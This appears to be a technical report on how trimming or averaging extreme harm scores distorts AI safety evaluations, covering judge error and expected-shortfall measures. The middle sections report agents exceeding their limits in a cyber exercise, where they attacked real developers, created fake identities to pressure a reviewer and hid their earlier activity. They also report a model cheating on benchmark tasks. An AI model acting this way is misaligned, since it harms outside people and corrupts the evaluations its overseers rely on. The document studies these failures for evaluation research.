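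An evaluator could test this for a safety score by taking many rewordings of harmful requests, as Angell and colleagues did, and recording the harm probability and distance of each one. If the rewordings with the highest harm probability were usually the most distant, trimming by distance would be particularly dangerous. If harm probability and distance were unrelated, trimming would still remove some failures, but only in proportion to their number.

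### Ten runs out of 122

Agents can fail in ways that a model giving a single answer can't. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, the institute gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

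In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

Mythos 5 failed in 21% of its 43 runs, Sol in 3% of its 35, and all the models together in 8% of the 122 runs. The effect of trimming therefore depends on whether the evaluator pools the models. The table assumes that the evaluator ranks runs from worst to best and rounds down the number of runs to trim.

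| What the evaluator cuts | Runs cut | Runs with unsanctioned actions left |
|---|---|---|
| The worst 5% of all runs | 6 | 4 |
| The worst 10% of all runs | 12 | 0 |
| The worst 5% of Mythos 5's runs | 2 | 7 |
| The worst 10% of Mythos 5's runs | 4 | 5 |
| The worst 5% of Sol's runs | 1 | 0 |

Cutting 10% of all the runs removes every failure, but cutting 10% of the Mythos 5 runs alone leaves five. The other models' clean runs make the pool larger, so the evaluator can discard more Mythos 5 runs.

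Any trim removes the most serious run first. In that run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, created fake identities to pressure the reviewer, and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Sol's run and four of Mythos 5's exposed attack tools to the internet through public relay services. The four runs left after a 5% cut would probably be of this milder kind, so an evaluator who read only those would get a poor idea of what had happened.

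These rates are rough. If the runs were independent, standard 95% intervals for the failure rate would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and about 0.5% to 15% for Sol. The other five models had no failures, but they made only 44 runs in total, too few to show that any of them would fail less than 5% of the time. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left instructions and account details online for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. One failure therefore made others more likely, so these intervals understate the uncertainty.

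Some of the runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding the intended limits. An evaluator might want to discard those runs as invalid. But AISI says the fault does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Later work suggests that the behaviour is not rare once a model is in such a situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 "frequently" attacked, even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It found similar results in models from other developers. It also recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning suggests that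 it thinks the situation is simulated, a common reason for dismissing a bad run.

Such behaviour may still be rare elsewhere. In its assessment of other incidents involving its models, Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where no one has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are in place. If so, a large mixed test with only a few hacking tasks would have a low average failure rate, and a 5% trim could remove nearly all the evidence that the model often behaves dangerously on those tasks.

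### The safest models lose the most information

Trimming hides the largest share of failures in the models that fail least. In Gray Swan's tracker, attacks on the open Nvidia model succeed within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. This means at least 6.3% of single attempts succeed on average, so some of the model's failures would remain after a 5% cut. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeed only 2.3% of the time even within 15 attempts, so the same cut would hide all its failures.

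Failure rates below 5% can differ greatly, which would weaken a developer's argument that trimming these failures is acceptable because a model with so few is already fairly safe. In Anthropic's published results, a single prompt-injection attempt was about fifteen times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5, but a 5% cut would give both models a failure rate of zero.

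## When is an extreme score a measurement error?

If a model produces harmful outputs less often than its judge makes mistakes, most of the highest harm scores may be wrong. This is the strongest reason for trimming them. Suppose one of a model's 1,000 outputs is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag about ten harmless outputs and 0.9 harmful ones, so only about 8% of the flagged outputs will be harmful.

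An evaluator who trusted this judge would report a failure rate of 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. A 5% cut would remove every alarm and give a rate of zero, which is off by only 0.1 percentage points instead of about 1.

The same judge does much better when failures are common.

| True failure rate | Real alarms per 10,000 outputs | False alarms per 10,000 outputs | Share of alarms that are real |
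|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

A judge can therefore look reliable in a validation test and still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 outputs. A classifier trained for the task detected 97.4% of the harmful outputs, and 83.5% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. If half of the outputs were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless ones. If only one in 1,000 outputs were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.5% of its flags would be correct.

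MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses automated judges to monitor them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that these judges flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model re-examined the flags and did not confirm 94% of them. After a supplier upgraded one judge model, the share of answers that passed a factual-accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to be sure that only the measurement had changed.

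### Searching for the worst output also finds the judge's errors

An evaluator who picks the highest of many scores will tend to pick an output that the judge overrated. Suppose a model produces 1,000 clumsy refusals, each with a true harm of 0.3, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score will be very close to 0.3, but the highest will typically be about 0.62. If the evaluator counts any score above 0.5 as harmful, the model will appear to have failed.

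Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a prediction model is accurate overall, but the option with the highest predicted result achieves nothing. The model's few large errors occur where its predictions are highest.

Repeated attacks on a language model give the judge more chances to flag a harmless output by mistake. Over 100 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of outputs from a model that never fails is as likely to raise an alarm as a perfect judge testing a model that fails 1% of the time. Some automated attacks also use the judge's scores to guide their search, so they may learn to produce text that the judge mistakes for harm.

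### How reliable are judges on attacked models?

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) compared automated judges' ratings with human labels. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, either directly or through one of four automated attacks. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored the outputs, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5.

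This produced 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so an output could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired others to label the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether the output was harmful.

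People rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of StrongREJECT's alarms were real. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, with 78% harmful, but it also reports that labels became less common from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% on the largest Gemma model's. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

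Changing the threshold for harm would not have solved the problem. Given one harmful and one harmless output from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge would have scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The test included only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excluded the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Judges may therefore be more accurate across all outputs than these results suggest. But the flagged outputs determine a worst-case score, and they are the ones that trimming removes.

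False alarms can also change which attack appears strongest. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its alarms that were real. In one comparison, an attack that makes many attempts with small random changes to the text fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. Beyer and colleagues had people check 400 flagged outputs and found that false alarms often affected repeated sampling less than a single attempt, because most runs of repeated sampling contained several harmful outputs.

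The number of alarms per request may explain part of this difference. If each alarm has a 22% chance of being real, ten independent alarms have a 92% chance of including at least one real failure. Alarms on the same request probably share some errors, so the true chance would be lower, but ten alarms are still better evidence than one. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

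They also propose a smaller test, ReliableBench, made up of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. This raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. But dropping the other 59 requests is a form of trimming and could hide failures in subjects that are hard to judge. The researchers suggest, for example, that subtle propaganda may be harder to detect than explicit violence. A model that is dangerous mainly because it produces propaganda might therefore look safer on the smaller test.

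Judges are only one source of noise. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) identify problems at four stages of an evaluation: choosing prompts, searching for attacks, generating responses and judging them. They blame small data sets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging.

Trimming does little to reduce the sampling error from a small data set. With one output for each of 100 prompts and a true failure rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, even if the judge makes no errors. Dropping the five worst outputs roughly halves the expected rate but leaves the standard deviation about the same.

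### Removing scores by size or by cause

Trimming scores by size deletes real and false alarms together, but an evaluator can separate them by having a person read the flagged outputs and removing only the wrong scores. The table shows average results for 1,000 outputs, using the judge from the first example and assuming the person makes no mistakes.

| Real failures | Alarms | Alarms left after a 5% cut | Failures confirmed by rechecking |
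|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 0 | 9 |
| 40 | 45.6 | usually 0 | 36 |

Rechecking shows the difference between these models, which the cut does not. At two minutes per output, a person could read eleven alarms in 22 minutes, while reading all 1,000 outputs would take about 33 hours.

Trimming can work poorly when judges give only pass or fail verdicts, as MagicSchool's figures show. MagicSchool tested 21 judges on 2,482 artificial cases, which gave about 52,000 verdicts. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures. Trimming 5% of the verdicts would have removed about 2,600 flags, chosen arbitrarily because all flags have the same score. On average, about 8 of the 24 real failures would have remained among the 1,400 flags left, the same 0.6% share as before.

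Instead, the company chose a suitable model for each judging task and rewrote many of the judges' instructions so that borderline answers would pass. Most judges now examine a suspicious answer up to three, four or five times and flag it only if it fails every time. On the same cases, the new system raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real.

This is a large improvement, but it shows less about safety than the totals suggest. At least 30 of the 43 confirmed failures were malformed or cut-off answers. The new system also caught all 570 examples of severe failures that Rohlfs and colleagues wrote, but they had deliberately made these examples unambiguous. The judge for student safety now passes anything that is a matter of opinion, so it may miss real failures that are less clear.

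Requiring every run to agree can also hide failures. If a judge detects a harmful output 90% of the time and its runs are independent, three runs will all flag it only 73% of the time. MagicSchool gives lower priority to cases where the runs disagree but still records them, so someone can return to them.

A second automated judge is cheaper than a person but may repeat the first judge's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on outputs that the other three judges had all misjudged.

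Even careful human rechecking biases the measured failure rate downward if people read only the outputs that the judge flagged. They can remove false alarms but can't find the harmful outputs that the judge missed. A developer who wants a low rate also has a reason to find fault with every flag. One safeguard is to have people recheck a mix of flagged and unflagged outputs without seeing the judge's scores.

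### Correcting a failure rate for judge error

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall failure rate without deciding which alarms are false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For harmful outputs, it is:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

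Suppose the judge with a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% detection flags 109 of 2,000 outputs, or 5.45%. The corrected failure rate is (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), which is 5%. For this judge, the flagged share overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below about 9.1% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

The formula works much less well when failures are rarer than false alarms, because it then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the judge should flag 10.9 of 1,000 outputs on average. If it flags 14, the corrected rate is 0.45%. If it flags 8, the corrected rate is −0.22%, which is impossible. About 35% of such tests would give a negative rate.

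The same problem affects pass-or-fail limits. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reverses the formula to calculate what share of outputs an imperfect judge should flag when a model is at its permitted failure rate. If that rate is 0.1%, this judge should flag 1.089% of outputs. If the model fails twice as often as permitted, the judge would flag 1.178%, less than one extra flag per 1,000 outputs.

Testing more outputs reduces the chance variation in the number of flags, but it doesn't make estimates of the judge's error rates more precise. Evaluators usually estimate those rates by comparing the judge's decisions with people's on a separate set of outputs. If they checked 1,000 harmless outputs and found ten false alarms, their estimated false-alarm rate of 1% would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the failure rate they were trying to measure.

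To reduce this part of the uncertainty to 0.03 points, they would need to check about 140,000 harmless outputs by hand, and after reading that many they could count the failures directly. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when the correction is more precise than measuring the rate directly with the same number of human labels. If the judge is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, the correction is more precise only when the failure rate is above about 1%, even with unlimited outputs for the judge to score. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the failure rate must be above about 6%.

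Rechecking the alarms avoids most of this difficulty. Once a person has removed the false ones, the evaluator only has to divide the remaining number by the detection rate. In the same example, 12,300 outputs would produce about 134 alarms, and reading those would give the failure rate with a standard error of 0.03 points, if the detection rate is known. A mistake in the detection rate also has less effect. Assuming 90% when it was really 80% would make the result about 11% too low.

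Comparing two models is harder still, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Correcting Claude 2.1's results with error rates measured on the other models would leave many of these false alarms in place.

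Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a comparison in which error rates borrowed from a single model gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The study measured judge quality as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. These were tests of knowledge, but the formula is the same for harmful outputs.

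### Choosing what to do with an invalid run

Knowing why a score is extreme doesn't always settle how to count it. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, faced this problem when measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

In its June report, METR (2026) says it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon three times, treating these attempts differently each time.

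| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

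Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for the estimate. It also relies on the remaining runs being a fair guide to what the model would have done without cheating. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, discarding those attempts would make it look more capable than it is.

Counting the cheating attempts as failures measures how often the model solves tasks legitimately, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model could sometimes have solved the task without cheating. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets the desired score by any means, including exploiting faults that exist only in the test. All three results depend on how well METR detected the cheating.

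METR still concluded, from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It also lists cheating among the model's undesirable tendencies. An evaluator who excludes a run from the ability measurement because the model cheated should therefore keep that run as evidence of how the model behaves.

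## Can one score be both stable and sensitive to the worst outputs?

An evaluator can average the worst 5% of scores instead of discarding them. This average, the 95% expected shortfall, rises with the failures that a 5% trim would hide. But false alarms raise it too, and if scores have no upper limit, a single wrong score can change it by any amount. Whether one measure can be both stable against errors and sensitive to rare disasters therefore depends largely on whether the scores have an upper limit.

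### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk at the 95% level is the 95% quantile of losses. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, define expected shortfall at level α as the average of all the quantiles above that level:

expected shortfall = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1

Here q(u) is the quantile at level u. For a list of scores, this is the average of the worst share 1 − α.

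In the earlier test of 1,000 outputs, 40 score 1.0 and the rest score 0.05. The worst 5% are the 40 failures and ten refusals, so the 95% expected shortfall is (40 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.05) / 50 = 0.81, while the 95% quantile and the trimmed mean are both 0.05. Each failure adds 0.019 to the expected shortfall, so three failures are enough to rank this model below the harmless but clumsy one that always scores 0.10.

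Expected shortfall is the average of the scores that trimming the top 5% removes. The ordinary mean is 0.95 times the average of the lower 950 scores plus 0.05 times the expected shortfall, or 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.088.

Software can get the calculation wrong when many scores are equal. Averaging every score at or above the 95% quantile gives 0.088, because all 1,000 scores are at least 0.05. Averaging only the scores above it gives 1.0. Emmer and colleagues include a correction for ties:

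expected shortfall = A + (A − q) × (P/(1 − α) − 1)

In this formula, q is the quantile, P is the share of scores at or above it, and A is the average of those scores. The example gives 0.088 + 0.038 × 19, which is 0.81 again.

Expected shortfall also hides information, but about frequent failures rather than the rare ones that trimming hides. It reaches 1.0 at the fiftieth failure and can't rise further, so a model that fails 60 times gets the same score as one that fails 600 times. The plain failure rate distinguishes them.

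### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

The main theoretical argument for expected shortfall is that it is always subadditive, meaning that the risk of a whole never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. Quantiles were not subadditive in the earlier example of a task that takes two outputs, and they can also fail to be subadditive for an agent that uses two tools. Suppose each tool causes a harmful action in 4% of runs, and harm is 1 for each failure and 0 otherwise. Each tool then has a 95% quantile of 0.

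Each tool has an expected shortfall of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, so the two add up to 1.6. The table shows total harm per run when the failures coincide and when they don't.

| How the tools fail | Runs with a failure | 95% quantile | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 4% | 0 | 1.6 |
| Independently | 7.84% | 1 | 1.03 |
| Never together | 8% | 1 | 1.0 |

An evaluator who tested the tools separately could add their expected shortfalls and know that the agent's expected shortfall is at most 1.6. Adding the tools' quantiles gives 0, which the agent's quantile can exceed. The quantile also makes the agent look safest when both tools fail in the same runs, even though those runs do twice the damage.

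*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* makes the same point with two bonds that never default together and proves that expected shortfall is subadditive for every distribution of losses. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* notes that value at risk might encourage a large firm to split into two smaller ones. Similarly, a developer could get a better result by testing an agent's tools separately.

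*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) calls the requirement that a risk measure be subadditive "somewhat controversial", since diversification isn't always beneficial. It also argues that value at risk meets the requirement in most relevant situations. Emmer and colleagues cite a result that supports this for independent losses with the same smoothly declining heavy tail. For such losses, value at risk is subadditive at sufficiently high levels unless the tail is so heavy that the expected loss is infinite.

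That is less reassuring for harm scores, which bunch at a few values instead of declining smoothly. At the 97% level, the rule holds for the two independent tools above, but not for tools that each fail 2% of the time. Longer runs make the problem more common. If each of ten independent steps fails between about 0.5% and 5% of the time, the 95% quantile is 0 for every step but at least 1 for the run.

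### The conflict with robustness

Cont and colleagues show that subadditivity conflicts with robustness across the whole procedure of measuring risk, in which a bank estimates the distribution of its losses from data and then calculates a number from it. According to *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011), they conflict because subadditivity makes a measure depend on extreme losses, and therefore on outliers.

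The conflict depends on using the classical test of robustness, which ignores how far a tiny share of the data moves, and on assuming that losses have no common upper limit. If one of 1,000 scores rises from 0 to 1,000, the 95% expected shortfall rises by about 20, because it averages the worst 50 scores. If that score rises to a million instead, the expected shortfall rises by about 20,000, even though only 0.1% of the data changes in both cases.

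Expected shortfall does count as robust if we also consider how far the data move. Emmer and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into another. Raising one score in 1,000 by 1,000 gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, and raising it by a million gives 1,000. The 95% expected shortfall never changes by more than 20 times this distance, so small changes in the data have limited effects on it.

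*Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2019) states that a quantile is robust only if it varies continuously around the chosen level. Harm scores can violate this condition. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are failures, turning one more refusal into a failure shifts the score distribution by a Wasserstein distance of less than 0.001, but it moves the 95% quantile from 0.05 to 1.0. The expected shortfall is already 1.0 and doesn't change.

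Krätschmer and colleagues treat robustness as a matter of degree, rather than sharply dividing measures into robust and non-robust, and give an index of how robust a measure is. More robust measures are generally less sensitive to the tail. This seems to describe an evaluator's choice better than a ban on either kind of measure would.

Emmer and colleagues also object that large losses in finance and insurance are real events. They suggest that insurers may even record large claims more accurately than small ones. This argument is weaker for AI evaluation, where most of the highest scores can be false alarms if failures are rare, but it becomes stronger once people have rechecked those scores.

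### Compromises that move the blind spot

Fitting a standard curve to the losses and calculating the tail from it can make expected shortfall less sensitive to an added loss. Emmer and colleagues report that Cont and colleagues found this method much less sensitive than using the historical data directly. But the curve may be badly wrong when harm scores are bunched. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the 1,000 scores gives a 95% expected shortfall of about 0.47 instead of 0.81.

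*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* proposes median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond the value at risk. For the worst 5% of scores, this is essentially the 97.5% quantile. In the 1,000-output test, it would reach 1.0 at the 26th failure instead of the 51st, but would stay at 0.05 for a model with 20 failures.

Another compromise is to trim the tail before averaging it, for example by dropping the worst 1% of scores and averaging the next 4%. This limits the effect of a few extreme scores, but it isn't subadditive. If two independent tools each fail 0.9% of the time, each has a trimmed shortfall of 0. A run that uses both fails 1.79% of the time and has a trimmed shortfall of about 0.20. Emmer and colleagues mention a published claim that a "modified expected shortfall" is both robust and coherent (subadditive, along with three other properties). They say the proof of coherence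 is wrong and that Cont and colleagues had already found that the measure isn't coherent.

### Why bank regulators changed measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall in its 2016 rules on market risk, mainly because value at risk doesn't capture the size of the losses beyond it. A bank with a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion, and no other possible loss, has a 99% value at risk of zero but a 97.5% expected shortfall of $360 million.

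The lower level kept the change from raising requirements for every bank. For normally distributed losses, 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. For the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, in which a value exceeds x with probability 1/x², value at risk is 10 and expected shortfall is 12.6. Banks whose losses have heavier tails therefore have to hold more capital.

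Regulators still use quantiles. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists both measures under the Basel rules, value at risk under the European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers, and expected shortfall under the Swiss Solvency Test. One practical objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to check against later events. If a bank forecasts a 95% quantile correctly, about 5% of its later losses will exceed it, so anyone can check the forecast by counting those losses. Expected shortfall is an average, so no equally simple count can check it.

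Emmer and colleagues suggest using four quantiles to check expected shortfall approximately. An evaluator might compare the 95%, 96.25%, 97.5% and 98.75% quantiles of a test with those of later monitoring data. In the 1,000-output test, these are 0.05, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, so the last three reveal the failures that the first misses. Their average across all four, 0.76, is close to the exact expected shortfall of 0.81.

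### Scores with an upper limit

The conflict between subadditivity and robustness disappears on a 0 to 1 scale. Embrechts and colleagues note that expected shortfall passes even the classical test of robustness for any uniformly integrable set of losses, which roughly means that rare, enormous losses contribute little to the average. Losses with a common upper limit always meet this condition.

The practical benefit is that one mistake can have only a limited effect on a summary. The table shows the most each summary can change when one of 1,000 scores is altered.

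| Summary | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | about 0.001 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 0.02 |
| 95% quantile | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 |

Expected shortfall is up to 20 times as sensitive as the mean, both to real failures and to judge errors. If a judge wrongly gives a score of 1.0 to ten outputs from a model that never fails, expected shortfall rises from 0.05 to 0.24, as it would for ten real failures. Because this sensitivity has a limit, the effect of judge errors is predictable, but evaluators still need to recheck high scores.

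A more sensitive score also varies more by chance. For a model that fails 4% of the time, the number of failures in 1,000 outputs has a standard deviation of about 6. Each failure adds 0.019 to the expected shortfall until it reaches its ceiling, so the score varies by roughly 0.1 between runs. Its relative variation is no greater than the failure count's, but an evaluator still shouldn't treat a difference of 0.1 between two models as meaningful.

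If scores have no upper limit, an evaluator can cap them, but the cap has to be a fixed number chosen before the test. The earlier capped mean used the scores' own 95% quantile as the cap, which hid all 40 failures because that quantile was 0.05.

The earlier set contains 99 distances between 0.01 and 0.99, plus one of 1,000. Its 95% expected shortfall is about 0.97 without the large distance and about 201 with it. If the evaluator caps every distance at 2, the expected shortfall with the large distance is 1.18, and it would be the same if that distance were a million. The trimmed mean, by contrast, barely changes when the large distance is included.

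A fixed cap limits the influence of an extreme score but, unlike trimming, still counts it as extreme. In that sense, one overall score can be both stable and sensitive to the worst outputs. For scores that are never negative, the capped expected shortfall also remains subadditive, because capping a total never gives more than capping each part and adding the results.

Capping discards information about severity above the cap. A distance of 3 and a distance of 1,000 both count as 2. Doubling every score also no longer doubles the result, so the measure isn't fully coherent. Ordinary harm scales already lose information about extreme severity. If a judge gives 1.0 both to working instructions for a small bomb and to a plan that could kill thousands, no later calculation can distinguish them.

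The Alignment Quality Index needs no cap for the pairs that matter most, because small distances are the dangerous ones and no distance can be below zero. An evaluator could average the distances of the closest 5% of safe-unsafe pairs instead of discarding them. The table applies this to the earlier example with 64 safe and 64 unsafe outputs.

| Unsafe outputs inside the safe group | 5% quantile | Average of the closest 5% |
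|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The first intruder lowers the average from 0.81 to 0.60, while the quantile barely moves until the fourth. But one harmless answer with the wrong label could lower the average just as much, so the evaluator would have to read the outputs in the closest pairs. The evaluator would also have to penalize the model for a lower average, whereas the published formulas don't penalize a lower pair-distance score.

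### When developers optimise the score

The choice of measure matters more once people try to improve their score on it. Embrechts and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of robustness missed this because they applied both measures to the same portfolio. In practice, banks choose different portfolios depending on which measure regulators use.

In one of their problems, an investor has to raise a fixed amount of money by accepting possible losses, each between zero and some maximum. To minimise 95% value at risk, the investor accepts the maximum loss in 5% of cases, which value at risk ignores, and a smaller fixed loss in the rest. If the maximum loss is slightly more common than the investor thought, value at risk jumps to the maximum.

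Embrechts and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, value at risk is unstable in this way for all three kinds of problem they study. Expected shortfall is generally stable, and when losses have a maximum, it is stable under every measure of closeness they consider. The best portfolio under expected shortfall can also have large losses in a few cases, but the score already includes those losses, so a small error about how often they occur changes the score only a little.

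They also tried minimising the worst value at risk over a range of slightly different models. In one example this removed the instability, but the chosen portfolio still had a small probability of a large loss. A safety margin can therefore stabilise a score that still ignores rare, large losses. *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) claims more broadly that robust risk measures always produce pathological positions called "Good Deals".

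A developer who selects models by their 95% quantile has a similar incentive. Failures can go undetected until they exceed 5%, so the selected model may have a failure rate just below that limit. If it fails on 5% of test prompts but 5.5% of real ones, its 95% quantile rises from 0.05 in testing to 1.0 in use.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a quantile-style limit during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Entesari and Fazlyab object to limiting only the average loss of safety. An average worsening of 0.05, for instance, could include 4% of examples that each worsen by more than 1. Their rule instead allows at most 5% of safety examples to worsen by more than 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the model's probability of giving the desired safe answer.

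Taken literally, that rule would ignore how badly the worst 5% deteriorate. But it switches abruptly between pass and fail, which makes it unsuitable for training, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother, stricter rule. With their settings, each example counts as ten times its worsening, or zero if it improves, and the average may not exceed 0.05.

The average worsening therefore can't exceed 0.005. Even if all of it fell on the worst 5% of examples, they would worsen by only 0.1 on average, so the smoother rule also limits the 95% expected shortfall. The rule still limits an average, but improvements on some examples can't offset worsening on others.

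Entesari and Fazlyab trained three open models for safety, then fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. A classifier estimated the probability of harm in each model's answers to 700 new harmful prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen-3.5-4B when the intended task was judging whether film reviews were positive.

| Measure of harm | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the safety limit |
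|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts above 0.4 | 35% | 55% | 34% |
| 90% quantile | 0.738 | 0.890 | 0.726 |
| 99% quantile | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.947 |
| Maximum | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

The limit preserved the model's earlier level of safety, which was poor, and the worst answers remained about as harmful as before. On the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, the share of prompts above 0.4 stayed at about 54%, while the 90% quantile rose from 0.78 to 0.84. An evaluator who looked only at the share would have missed the deterioration.

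It is also unclear how much the 5% allowance mattered. In a separate test on the smaller model, raising the allowance from 1% to 20% left the share of prompts above 0.4 at about 31%. The training checked the limit only on small random batches, so Entesari and Fazlyab can't guarantee that the model met it throughout.

### Ranking eleven models by expected shortfall

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, ranked eleven language models by 95% expected shortfall. Each model answered the same 901 socially sensitive prompts once, and three judge models rated every answer for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. For each prompt, the researchers combined the four ratings into a harm score H between 0 and 1, then converted it to a "log-risk" of about −log(1 − H). A model's expected shortfall is its average log-risk on roughly its worst 45 prompts.

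The table shows six of the eleven models. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of each model's total log-risk that came from the worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean | 95% expected shortfall | Share from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
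| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

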